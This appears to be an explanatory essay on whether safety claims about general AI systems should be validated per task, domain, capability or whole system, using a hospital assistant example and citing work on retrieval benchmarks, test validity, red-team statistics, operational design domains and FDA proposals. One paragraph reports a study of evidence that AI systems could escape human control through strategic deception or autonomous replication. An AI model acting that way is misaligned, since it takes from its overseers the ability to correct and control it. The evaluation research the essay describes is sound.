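# At what level should safety claims about general AI systems be validated: task, domain, capability or whole system?

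## What a safety claim covers and the levels at which it can be tested

A general AI system is a product that people can use for many purposes without rebuilding it. The same assistant drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions. Under the EU AI Act, the model inside such a product counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". That breadth makes it hard to say what a given piece of safety evidence shows. A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a named harm, or will cause it only below a stated rate, under stated conditions. Validation means gathering evidence that the claim holds in those conditions.

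The level of validation is the range of uses that one body of evidence has to cover. Four levels recur in the debate. A task is one defined job with recognisable success and failure, such as flagging appendicitis on a CT scan. A domain is a field or setting with many tasks, such as emergency medicine. A capability category is an ability, or a class of dangerous ability, that shows up in many tasks, such as calculating doses or breaking into computers. The whole system is everything the product does for anyone who uses it.

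### One assistant, four claims

Suppose a hospital installs a general assistant and gives it three jobs. It summarises records for doctors, advises patients at home on how urgently they need care, and calculates drug doses for nurses. Someone at the hospital has to sign a statement that it is safe. That statement could take any of these forms (the rates are invented):

| Level | Safety claim about the hospital's assistant |
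|---|---|
| Task | When a nurse enters a child's weight and a drug from the hospital's list, the dose is off by more than a tenth in fewer than 1 in 10,000 calculations. |
| Domain | In the emergency department, the assistant's output delays urgent treatment for fewer than 1 in 5,000 patients. |
| Capability category | Wherever a request calls for a dose, in any department, the assistant miscalculates fewer than 1 time in 1,000. |
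| Whole system | Across all requests from staff and patients, fewer than 1 in a million leads to serious harm. |

The task claim is the easiest to check, because a pharmacist can work out the right answer, but it covers the least. It does not cover adults, drugs off the list, or requests where a doctor asks for a dose while also asking for a summary and the assistant has to find the patient's weight in the notes. A claim about the whole emergency department covers such mixed requests, but not the maternity ward. Its overall failure rate does not show which job the failures come from, and a low average could hide a high rate for people with one uncommon condition.

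The capability claim holds across departments, but it covers only the calculation. It leaves out whether the drug was the right one, whether the assistant mistook a weight in pounds for kilograms, and whether a tired nurse would catch the mistake. The whole-system claim covers every use, but there is no complete list of "all requests" from which to draw test cases. Next month, staff will ask for things nobody asked for this month, and the rate will change with the mix of requests.

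### Model, system and deployment

Each of these claims also needs a subject, and "the assistant" could mean a model, a system or a deployment. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of them. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act similarly treats a model as a system only once further components, such as a user interface, are added. In the hospital, those components include the vendor's written instructions, the link to patient records and the filters on what the assistant may answer. A deployment is that system in use in one place, with particular patients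 and staff who have their own habits.

The distinction between a model and the application built on it can affect who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues recount the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the material. The distinction also matters for safety evidence. Xia and Zhu (2024) observe in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* that a good test result for a parking aid's object recognition does not show that the car is safe, since the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

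Adding document retrieval to a model can make its answers much less safe, even though its parameters stay the same. The hospital's assistant would use retrieval-augmented generation, which means it would fetch passages from records and guidelines and place them beside the user's question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) isolated the effect of this step on five open models. Each model received 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with Wikipedia articles that included the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated articles. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the questions correctly without documents and 41.3% when the articles included the answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 15.9% and 82.9%. Automated safety raters ranked Qwen third safest of the five without documents and least safe when the articles included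 the answer. These are small models, and the benchmark leaves out medical advice, so the figures can't be applied directly to the hospital's assistant.

Testing the model alone still has some value. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An et al., 2025) found that the ranking of models from safe to unsafe mostly stayed the same when retrieval was added. Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers from a model alone did so again with documents present, and new unsafe answers also appeared. A hospital can therefore treat a poor result for the model as a warning about the system, but a good result is weaker evidence that the system is safe.

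Performance can drop even further between system tests and deployment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some worked with one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at judging urgency.

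The transcripts show where performance was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message held only part of the necessary information. When a model did mention a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a newer assistant may ask better questions, so the gap today could be much smaller. But if a hospital makes a claim about what patients do after receiving advice, that claim is about the deployment, and the hospital cannot measure its own gap with a test that leaves patients out.

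### From a score to a claim

Once the subject is fixed, the next question is what a test result lets anyone conclude about it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes its answer from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. It quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, "valid" and "invalid" describe the inference from a score of 95% on a dosing quiz to "safe on the ward", not the score itself.

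In their procedure, the claimant first identifies the object of the claim, which may be a criterion or a construct. A tester can measure a criterion directly, such as accuracy on dose questions from the hospital's drug list. A construct is abstract, like clinical judgement or trustworthiness, and a tester can measure it only through proxies. The claimant then states the claim in full, and finally asks whether the evidence links what the tester measured to the object of the claim. The claimant needs more evidence when the gap between the two is wider.

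The evidence needed depends on the gap between what was measured and what is claimed. If the tester measured what the claim is about, it is enough to show that the test covered the relevant cases (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). If the claim is about something else that can be measured, the tester must also show that the measured quantity predicts it (criterion validity). If the claim is about a construct, the tester must show that the test captures that abstract quality and not, for example, skill at answering multiple-choice questions (construct validity). The framework also includes consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score.

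*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen et al., 2025), a policy brief on the framework, uses the GPQA benchmark to show that a high score supports a narrow claim much better than a broad one. GPQA has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates score only 65% on it. A high score mostly justifies the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields needs more evidence, because GPQA has no open-ended questions and omits fields such as medicine and engineering. The claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported. To defend it, a developer would have to cover other types of reasoning, compare the results with independent reasoning tests, and show that the ability extends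 beyond science to logical puzzles or philosophy.

Bean and colleagues scored their three models on 236 licensing-exam questions that matched the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time, and across scenarios exam scores and users' success rates were largely uncorrelated. The exam may well measure medical knowledge, but it lacks criterion validity as a predictor of how patients fare with the assistant. A hospital that cited exam scores to support a claim about the assistant's urgency advice would be making the GPQA mistake with higher stakes.

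Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate their framework mainly with claims about what models can do. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied it to safety evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. No study achieved high external validity, and they add that responsible research may be unable to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. The ratings rest on judgement. Three of the authors scored each study and settled differences by majority vote. Another panel might grade some studies differently, but such differences are less likely to explain a result of zero out of 19.

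### What a test must satisfy to predict behaviour in use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but the conditions apply to any safety test.

A test needs enough trials to support the failure rate being claimed. If a system fails at a true rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59.4% chance of a clean run, so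 this test cannot establish a rate that low. To support the hospital's task claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 dose calculations without a failure. They would need about three million clean trials to support the whole-system claim of a rate below 1 in a million.

Those counts assume that the results of different prompts are independent, but test-writers often produce many variants of one template, and their results may be correlated. Kaur applies the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation among their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

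The test inputs must also resemble the real ones, and Kaur argues that no number of trials makes up for a mismatch. If all the harm comes from a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but very common in use, the test comes back clean however long it runs, while the deployment fails most of the time. For the hospital, the missing kind might be questions about patients on dialysis. A clean result therefore puts no limit on harm in deployment without a further assumption about how the test requests relate to the real ones. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it may seem, because the queries came from ordinary users and the benchmarks imitate attackers, whose real traffic nobody has published at scale.

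The remaining condition is that success must generalise beyond the particular test items. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and comply when the user puts it in the past tense or in another language. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a larger margin of error, and some pairs of models that differ significantly in benchmark accuracy do not differ significantly in generalised accuracy. Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the test, so it does not show how a model will handle different kinds of input.

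Kaur also concludes that a harm rate depends not only on the model but on how the testers elicited the behaviour, how they scored it, which threat they had in mind and how they sampled. A rate without those details is not yet a safety claim.

### The reference-class problem

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the hospital, that might be the rate of harmful errors in a set of requests. Choosing a level of validation means choosing that set, which was a difficult problem even before computers existed.

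Suppose a parent, writing in Portuguese, asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol to give a seven-year-old with kidney disease. The assistant errs on 1 in 1,000 dose questions, 1 in 200 questions in Portuguese, and 1 in 50 questions about kidney disease. All three rates may be accurate, but they imply different probabilities of an error on this request. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) formally states that the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. In a stock example from philosophy, 99% of the people at a rodeo did not pay to get in, compared with 10% of the Boy Scouts there and a third of the Canadians. Alfred was at the rodeo and is both a Canadian and a former Scout, so the statistics support three different estimates of the chance that he did not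 pay.

Narrowing the class to cases that resemble this one in every respect doesn't solve the problem, because narrower classes have less data, and the class of requests exactly like the parent's contains only that request. A different theory of probability doesn't help either. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises under every interpretation of probability. The philosopher Arjun Devanesan finds the same problem underlying doctors' judgements about individual patients, where the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the doctor's degree of belief.

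Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions for large numbers of cases. If two statistical models of the assistant's error rate fit the known data equally well but disagree about many requests, there are enough disputed requests to check against outcomes, and the check will show that at least one model is wrong. A hospital with thousands of requests could correct its estimates this way if someone recorded which answers were wrong. The method does not establish the chance of error on a single request, which errors matter, or which patients deserve a separate error rate.

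Someone therefore has to choose the class. Medical regulators do so by tying evidence to the intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers its product. For general AI systems there are four main views. The narrowest is that a safety claim is only as good as the tests of the specific task or domain it covers. The second is that evaluators should test capabilities and competencies, because the same abilities and failures recur across many uses. The third is that they should validate the whole model, because some dangers are present in every product built on it. The fourth is that no single level is enough, and that a sound case needs layers of evidence, each supporting the part of the claim it can address.

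## The case for validating each task or domain of use

Ibuprofen is reasonable advice for most adults with a headache but dangerous advice for someone with kidney failure, so a tester can't judge the advice without knowing who asked. People who favor validating each task, the narrowest of the four levels, think most safety questions about general AI systems depend on context in the same way. They argue that calling a system safe means little until someone states what it is for, who will use it and under what conditions.

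### Phishing emails and missing context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) illustrate the argument with phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. Language models can write persuasive phishing emails, as the two confirmed in small tests using public information about individual people. But a phishing email is an ordinary email that might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked webpage, which the attacker never shows the model. A marketing department could ask for much the same text, so a model that refused every phishing request would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can ask a meaningful safety question about a model without specifying a context.

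They find the same pattern with biological weapons and propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, as legitimate researchers do. A propagandist could have a strictly truthful model summarise real news stories and add the misleading context separately.

Because the model lacks the context, Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse placed where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. A company can validate such defences by measuring how many machine-written phishing emails get past its own filters, but no test could support the claim that a model cannot help with phishing.

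*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) restates the argument by splitting a phishing attack into steps: scanning social media, picking targets, writing the messages and using harvested credentials to exploit accounts. It argues that no step is malicious in itself, and that only the attacker's own code contains the information about how the steps combine. The last step is a poor example, because using harvested credentials is rarely legitimate. The argument is also stronger for a model that writes a single email than for an agent that carries out the whole attack, because the agent has access to every step, although an attacker could still divide the work among separate sessions. Developers could give the model more information about its users, but the essay warns that a model with access to personal data creates new ways to steal that data.

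The argument is narrower than the title of the 2024 essay suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, in which they include students cheating on their homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and adversarial inputs, which they do not analyse in full. They also name exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used and which models should therefore refuse to produce. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model level and sometimes further downstream.

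They also set aside overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say that studying models makes sense. The hospital from the previous section faces this risk when its assistant tells patients how urgently they need care, so the phishing argument can't show that the hospital should validate this job separately. The case for doing so comes from safety engineering.

### Reliable parts and rated parts

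In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes a lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A component can do everything its designers specified and still contribute to an accident because of how it interacts with other components and with people. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They class good results on safety, bias or alignment benchmarks as properties of a component, which they consider necessary but not enough to establish that a deployed system is safe.

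Kroll and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of evidence from the wrong setting. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The MAX version had key differences that nobody communicated to the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues also describe business pressure that led Boeing to suppress safety work, so the case does not isolate the level of validation as the cause. But it does show how a company can rely on a system's good record in one use instead of testing it in another.

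Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that the word "safe" has no meaning without a specified use. They compare a model with a metal rod, which an engineer rates for a certain load, time and temperature range. The same rod may pass at one temperature and fail at another. Language models have no comparable specification of what they must do, what they must not do and where nobody should use them. Red-teamers can check them for known failures, but have no agreed line between a pass and a fail. On this argument, a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating its safe uses, showing that it met a standard for them and telling people not to use it elsewhere.

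That last step goes too far. Writing a standard for a rod doesn't change how strong the rod is, and a model without a specification might turn out to harm nobody. But without a specification, nobody is entitled to claim that the model is safe. This weaker conclusion is enough for the narrow view, which is about claims and the evidence for them. It still leaves a difficulty, because a specification depends on the judgment of the people who wrote it, and a rod that meets a bad standard can still break.

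### Khlaaf's operational design domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) proposes using an operational design domain to write the missing specification. The concept comes from automated driving, where it means the written list of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The University of Warwick (2024) reports that aviation and shipping have since adopted the idea.

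Khlaaf observes that most assessments of algorithms audit general properties and ignore the conditions of use. She writes that this has made evaluating the risk and safety of general models "intractable", because they have so many applications, each with its own risks. Without stated conditions of use, developers and deployers also cannot tell when a system is operating outside the conditions in which it works as intended. A car that can safely drive itself on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. A critic could reply that better methods will make general evaluation manageable. Khlaaf's answer is that it would be unproductive to assume that anyone must solve that problem first.

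She also starts with the conditions of use because careful construction gives much less assurance about the behaviour of a machine-learning model than about that of conventional software. Engineers gain confidence in conventional software partly by building it with strict methods that make certain faults unlikely, but the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. Showing that a system does what its makers intended does not show that it is safe either, because a system can meet its specification perfectly and still cause harm.

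An operational design domain for AI, in her scheme, has at least five categories:

- the application or domain, such as human health, law or finance;
- the users and agents, from the end user to the people who labelled the training data;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data, source code, interface or maintenance;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability, language and pregnancy;
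- assets, such as data, equipment and money.

The entry for users has to state what any human "in the loop" is there to do. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles, including correcting the system, adding friction and providing accountability. The distinction matters on a hospital ward, where Kroll and colleagues describe nurses taking the blame when they fail to catch a chatbot recommending a drug that the patient must not take. If the hospital's safety claim relies on nurses to catch errors, the hospital has to test whether they do.

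To derive hazards from the list, assessors first choose one application and one level of detail, such as the product specification or the code. They then go through every category and subcategory, including those that look harmless, and ask what could go wrong when these combine. They record each hazard in a table, with its source, its trigger, an entry for each category and the likely effects. They rate the hazard by severity and frequency, propose a mitigation, rate it again and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. The mitigations become the system's safety requirements. A general model used in several domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same risk may have different causes and consequences in each.

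One row of Khlaaf's table concerns software that classifies skin cancer. The hazard comes from training data that under-represents some groups, and the trigger is a patient whose skin is not white. The protected characteristic is race, and the likely effect is a missed cancer. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning "critical" severity and "probable" frequency. Another assessor could reasonably choose "catastrophic", the category that includes death, since a missed skin cancer can kill. Assessors can use the table to identify such a disagreement, but not to resolve it.

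The procedure also does not produce a failure rate. Khlaaf calls estimating likelihoods an open problem and leaves it outside her paper. Her list still helps anyone estimating them, because it describes the population of requests from which to draw test cases. A whole-system claim has no such population to draw from.

### Why a defined task is easier to evaluate

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluations of a system with one task can be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. Suppose a developer trains a model to flag appendicitis on CT scans, then compares its answers with the known diagnoses for scans held back from training. This evaluation can be targeted because everyone knows what the model is supposed to do. It can be well scoped because evaluators can describe the inputs, abdominal scans, and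 cover them adequately. It can be reproducible because another team with the same scans and the same measure of success should get the same result.

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose systems lose all three properties. Developers train a language model on objectives such as predicting the next word, which don't define good medical advice. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the relationship between those scores and real tasks is often "quite tenuous". Product developers then change the model's behaviour with instructions and further training. Two teams can get markedly different behaviour from the same model on what seems to be the same task, so results that cover only a few of these choices don't reliably predict how the model will behave under others.

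Wang and colleagues apply this to California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that such an assessment leaves out the users, the product's design and the organisation around it, all of which affect whether harm occurs.

But a single well-defined task doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States, using healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs could have been targeted, well scoped and reproducible and still have missed this bias.

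Choosing a specific use gives the hospital much of what it needs for validation and what a general system lacks. Doctors can agree on the right level of urgency for a set of test cases, and the hospital can describe the patients it expects. Reproducibility takes more work because the vendor may update the model and the hospital may reword its instructions, so the claim has to name a fixed version of the model and the instructions.

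### An operational design domain for urgency advice

Makers of symptom checkers already publish parts of such a list. Ada offers its product for non-emergency assessments by people aged 16 or over and asks that they have eighth-grade language skills. Symptoma's *Medical Device* page excludes people under 18, pregnant women and anyone with signs of a heart attack or stroke. eMed restricts its triage tool to users over 16 but lets them use it on behalf of patients of any age. For AI that makes clinical predictions, *From principles to practice* (2026) also calls for the input variables, the model version and the rules for revalidating after a change.

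The hospital's own list might look like this (the details and rates are invented):

| Element | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the users who need care the same day, the assistant tells fewer than 1 in 1,000 to wait longer. |
| Task | It advises on one new health problem and recommends an ambulance, same-day care, a routine appointment or self-care. It does not diagnose or give doses. |
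| System | One named version of the model, with fixed instructions, filters and guideline library, inside the hospital's patient app. |
| Inputs | Typed English or Portuguese, plus answers to set questions about age, pregnancy, medicines and when the problem began. No photographs, recordings or test results. |
| Users | Patients aged 18 or over, at home, who write about themselves and read at the level of a 14-year-old. |
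| Staff | A triage nurse who can take over any conversation within ten minutes. |
| Exclusions | The system passes people who are pregnant, on dialysis, in cancer treatment or thinking of suicide to the nurse. It tells people with crushing chest pain, signs of a stroke or severe trouble breathing to call an ambulance, and gives no other advice. |
| End of the claim | The claim does not hold while no nurse is on duty. It ends if anyone changes the model, instructions, filters or guidelines, or if more than 2% of a week's conversations fall outside this list. The hospital must then test again. |

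The line on exclusions is the hardest to write. Patients who are told in a leaflet "do not use in an emergency" have to make the very judgement they opened the app for, and participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often got that judgement wrong. The hospital therefore cannot rely on a warning to exclude emergencies. Its system has to recognise them from what patients type and hand them over, and the tests have to include patients who describe a stroke as "feeling a bit odd".

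The list should also describe what people actually do. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide for developers of clinical AI, advises them to work from how staff and users really behave and to include emergencies and maintenance as well as routine use. For instance, a daughter may type for her father, even though patients are listed as writing about themselves. If the hospital finds this is common, it can add relatives to the list and test the app with them, or have the app ask who is typing.

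The condition that ends the claim is useful only if someone can observe when it occurs. Aviation guidance, as Torens and Gupta (2025) summarise it, requires environmental conditions to be monitored while an AI system is operating. An aircraft has instruments to measure its altitude, but the hospital has none for a patient's reading level, so staff would have to check a sample of conversations.

A stricter design prevents the system from acting outside the list. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) puts a checking layer between an agent's plan and its execution. The layer cuts the plan back to the part that falls inside the operational design domain. The domain also covers what an institution permits, so a robot that can get through a crowded hospital corridor may still have to stay out at certain hours. Any action outside the domain voids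 all the guarantees that depend on staying inside it, however capable the robot is. Such checks are easier to write for corridors and opening hours than for free text, where the layer would itself have to determine whether a patient is describing an excluded condition.

### When there is no fixed list of uses

The obvious objection is that no one can list every use of a general system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, accept that general-purpose AI can exceed the "context-specific bounds" of established assurance methods. Even narrow products have this problem. Ada explains that listing every indication for its symptom checker would not be feasible, because so many conditions cause symptoms. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls defining an operational design domain "challenging" and proposes deriving it from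 data.

Part of the answer is that the list contains conditions of use, not individual requests. Driving has the same difficulty, since nobody can enumerate every situation on the road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* says that test cases should cover all the essential scenarios in the design, a goal it describes as ambitious. The hospital needs to decide whether adults with sore throats are on the list and then test the system on enough such cases, without having to foresee every sentence a patient might type.

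Supporters of validating each task or domain would make no safety claim about uses that nobody has listed. A developer may still sell an assistant that does thousands of things and publish evidence for the twelve it has tested, but it should say that nobody knows whether the other uses are safe. On this view, the lack of a complete list limits what the developer may claim but does not count against the method, because no method could support a safety claim about every use.

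The reply suits a hospital, which can decide what it offers patients and switch off what it has not tested. It suits the developer of a public assistant less well, because each new claim needs its own tests and customers will keep using the product for things that are not on the list. It also gives little protection against people who mean harm, since excluding a use will not deter someone who wants to build a weapon. For such cases, Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Their examples include engineered pandemics, where waiting to see how people use a model could mean acting too late.

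## The case for validating capabilities and competencies

A doctor's licence covers far more cases than anyone has tested the doctor on. Examiners test medical students on a sample of questions, and senior colleagues supervise new doctors for some years. Doctors then treat people whose particular mix of illnesses and medicines never came up in training, without anyone requiring a separate trial for each mix.

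Supporters of capability testing think the same approach can work for general AI systems. The hospital's assistant uses much the same abilities whether a patient asks about a sore throat or a swollen ankle. It has to ask the right questions, notice danger, calculate correctly and recognise when it doesn't know. If testers measure those abilities well, the argument goes, the hospital will have some evidence about how the assistant handles complaints that nobody listed, which validating each task doesn't provide.

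### Proposals to license AI

Two groups of medical researchers have proposed licensing software in the way clinicians are licensed. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues (2025) consider device approval a poor fit for software that can take on much of a clinician's work. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) published another licensing framework in *JAMA*. Both proposals follow the stages of a clinician's career, with an examination, then a period of supervised practice, then periodic reassessment.

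An examination can sample a wide range of knowledge cheaply and without risk to patients, but it takes place outside the clinic. Supervised practice tests the system with real patients while a qualified person can still catch its mistakes. Reassessment deals with change, which is a bigger problem for software than for people because a vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, while a doctor's knowledge goes out of date over years.

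A device authorisation covers an intended use, but a licence is granted to a practitioner, who may take on cases that no examiner foresaw. This broader permission is useful only if the practitioner's competence extends to those cases.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the idea on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states that this discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from companies. The law firm Covington says in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA issued a first discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance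 followed years later.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) summarises the FDA's reasoning, which starts from open-ended input. Nobody tests clinicians on every situation they might meet, and nobody could test a device on every question a patient might type. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions and has lobbied for some of the ideas in the FDA's paper. The FDA cites the framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, among other works. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the features of medical careers on which the FDA modelled its approach: training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

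How much evidence a device needs would depend on its risk, which the FDA places on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information without a recommendation, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

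Several circumstances can move a device on this grid. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the same output may carry more risk when it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. A plain measurement can be risky if the user cannot check it. A conversation that begins with general information can drift into directing treatment, so the FDA would judge realistic conversations as a whole. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive.

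The hospital's three jobs fall in different places on this grid. Advising patients at home on how urgently they need care ranks high in risk, because the advice directs an action, a mistake can kill, and the patient can't check it. Dose calculations for nurses also direct an action, but a trained person sees the answer before it affects the patient. Summaries for doctors look safest, but their risk may be higher because a doctor can't notice an omitted allergy without reading the full record.

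A company still cannot tell from the grid what it must do. Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions correspond to the three existing classes of medical device. The FDA also leaves open whether a given function counts as a medical device.

### Ten competencies, tested in the finished product

Evaluation before sale would have two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking here means large-scale testing outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, from which a company and the agency would choose according to the device's intended use and risk. The last group applies only to agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks or use other software. This table condenses Innolitics' account of the list:

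| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Timely alarms as a patient's story changes, with neither false reassurance nor needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to trick prompts, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Admitting uncertainty where information is contested or outdated, and handing over to a clinician |
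| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, drug interactions, contraindications and special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, a full range of possible causes, no premature conclusion |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
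| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language the user understands, empathy, no coercion, no encouragement of blind trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Stable answers over repeated runs, rewordings, changes of order and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Plans within safe limits, detection of tool errors, a human check before irreversible steps |

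Such a list can expose gaps in a claim about one task. The hospital's claim about urgency advice was that the assistant tells fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the users who need same-day care to wait longer. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would meet that claim, but under the FDA's first element, the needless visits would also count as failures. The element on quantitative analysis also covers more than arithmetic, since it includes mistaking pounds for kilograms.

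The FDA insists on testing the final product, configured as the maker intends to deploy it, and not just the foundation model (the general model on which companies build products). Wilson Sonsini explains that instructions, document retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all change performance. The document-retrieval experiments described earlier support this point. Model developers could also file confidential information about their models with the agency, but each device maker would still have to test its own product.

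This makes the FDA's proposal less general than the comparison with a licence suggests. The competencies recur across devices, but the evidence for them applies only to one product with one intended use. Two companies that build symptom checkers on the same model would each have to show that theirs recognises a stroke, though they could use the same test. Innolitics expects shared tests to give FDA reviewers scores they can compare across products, which they cannot do when every company writes its own tests.

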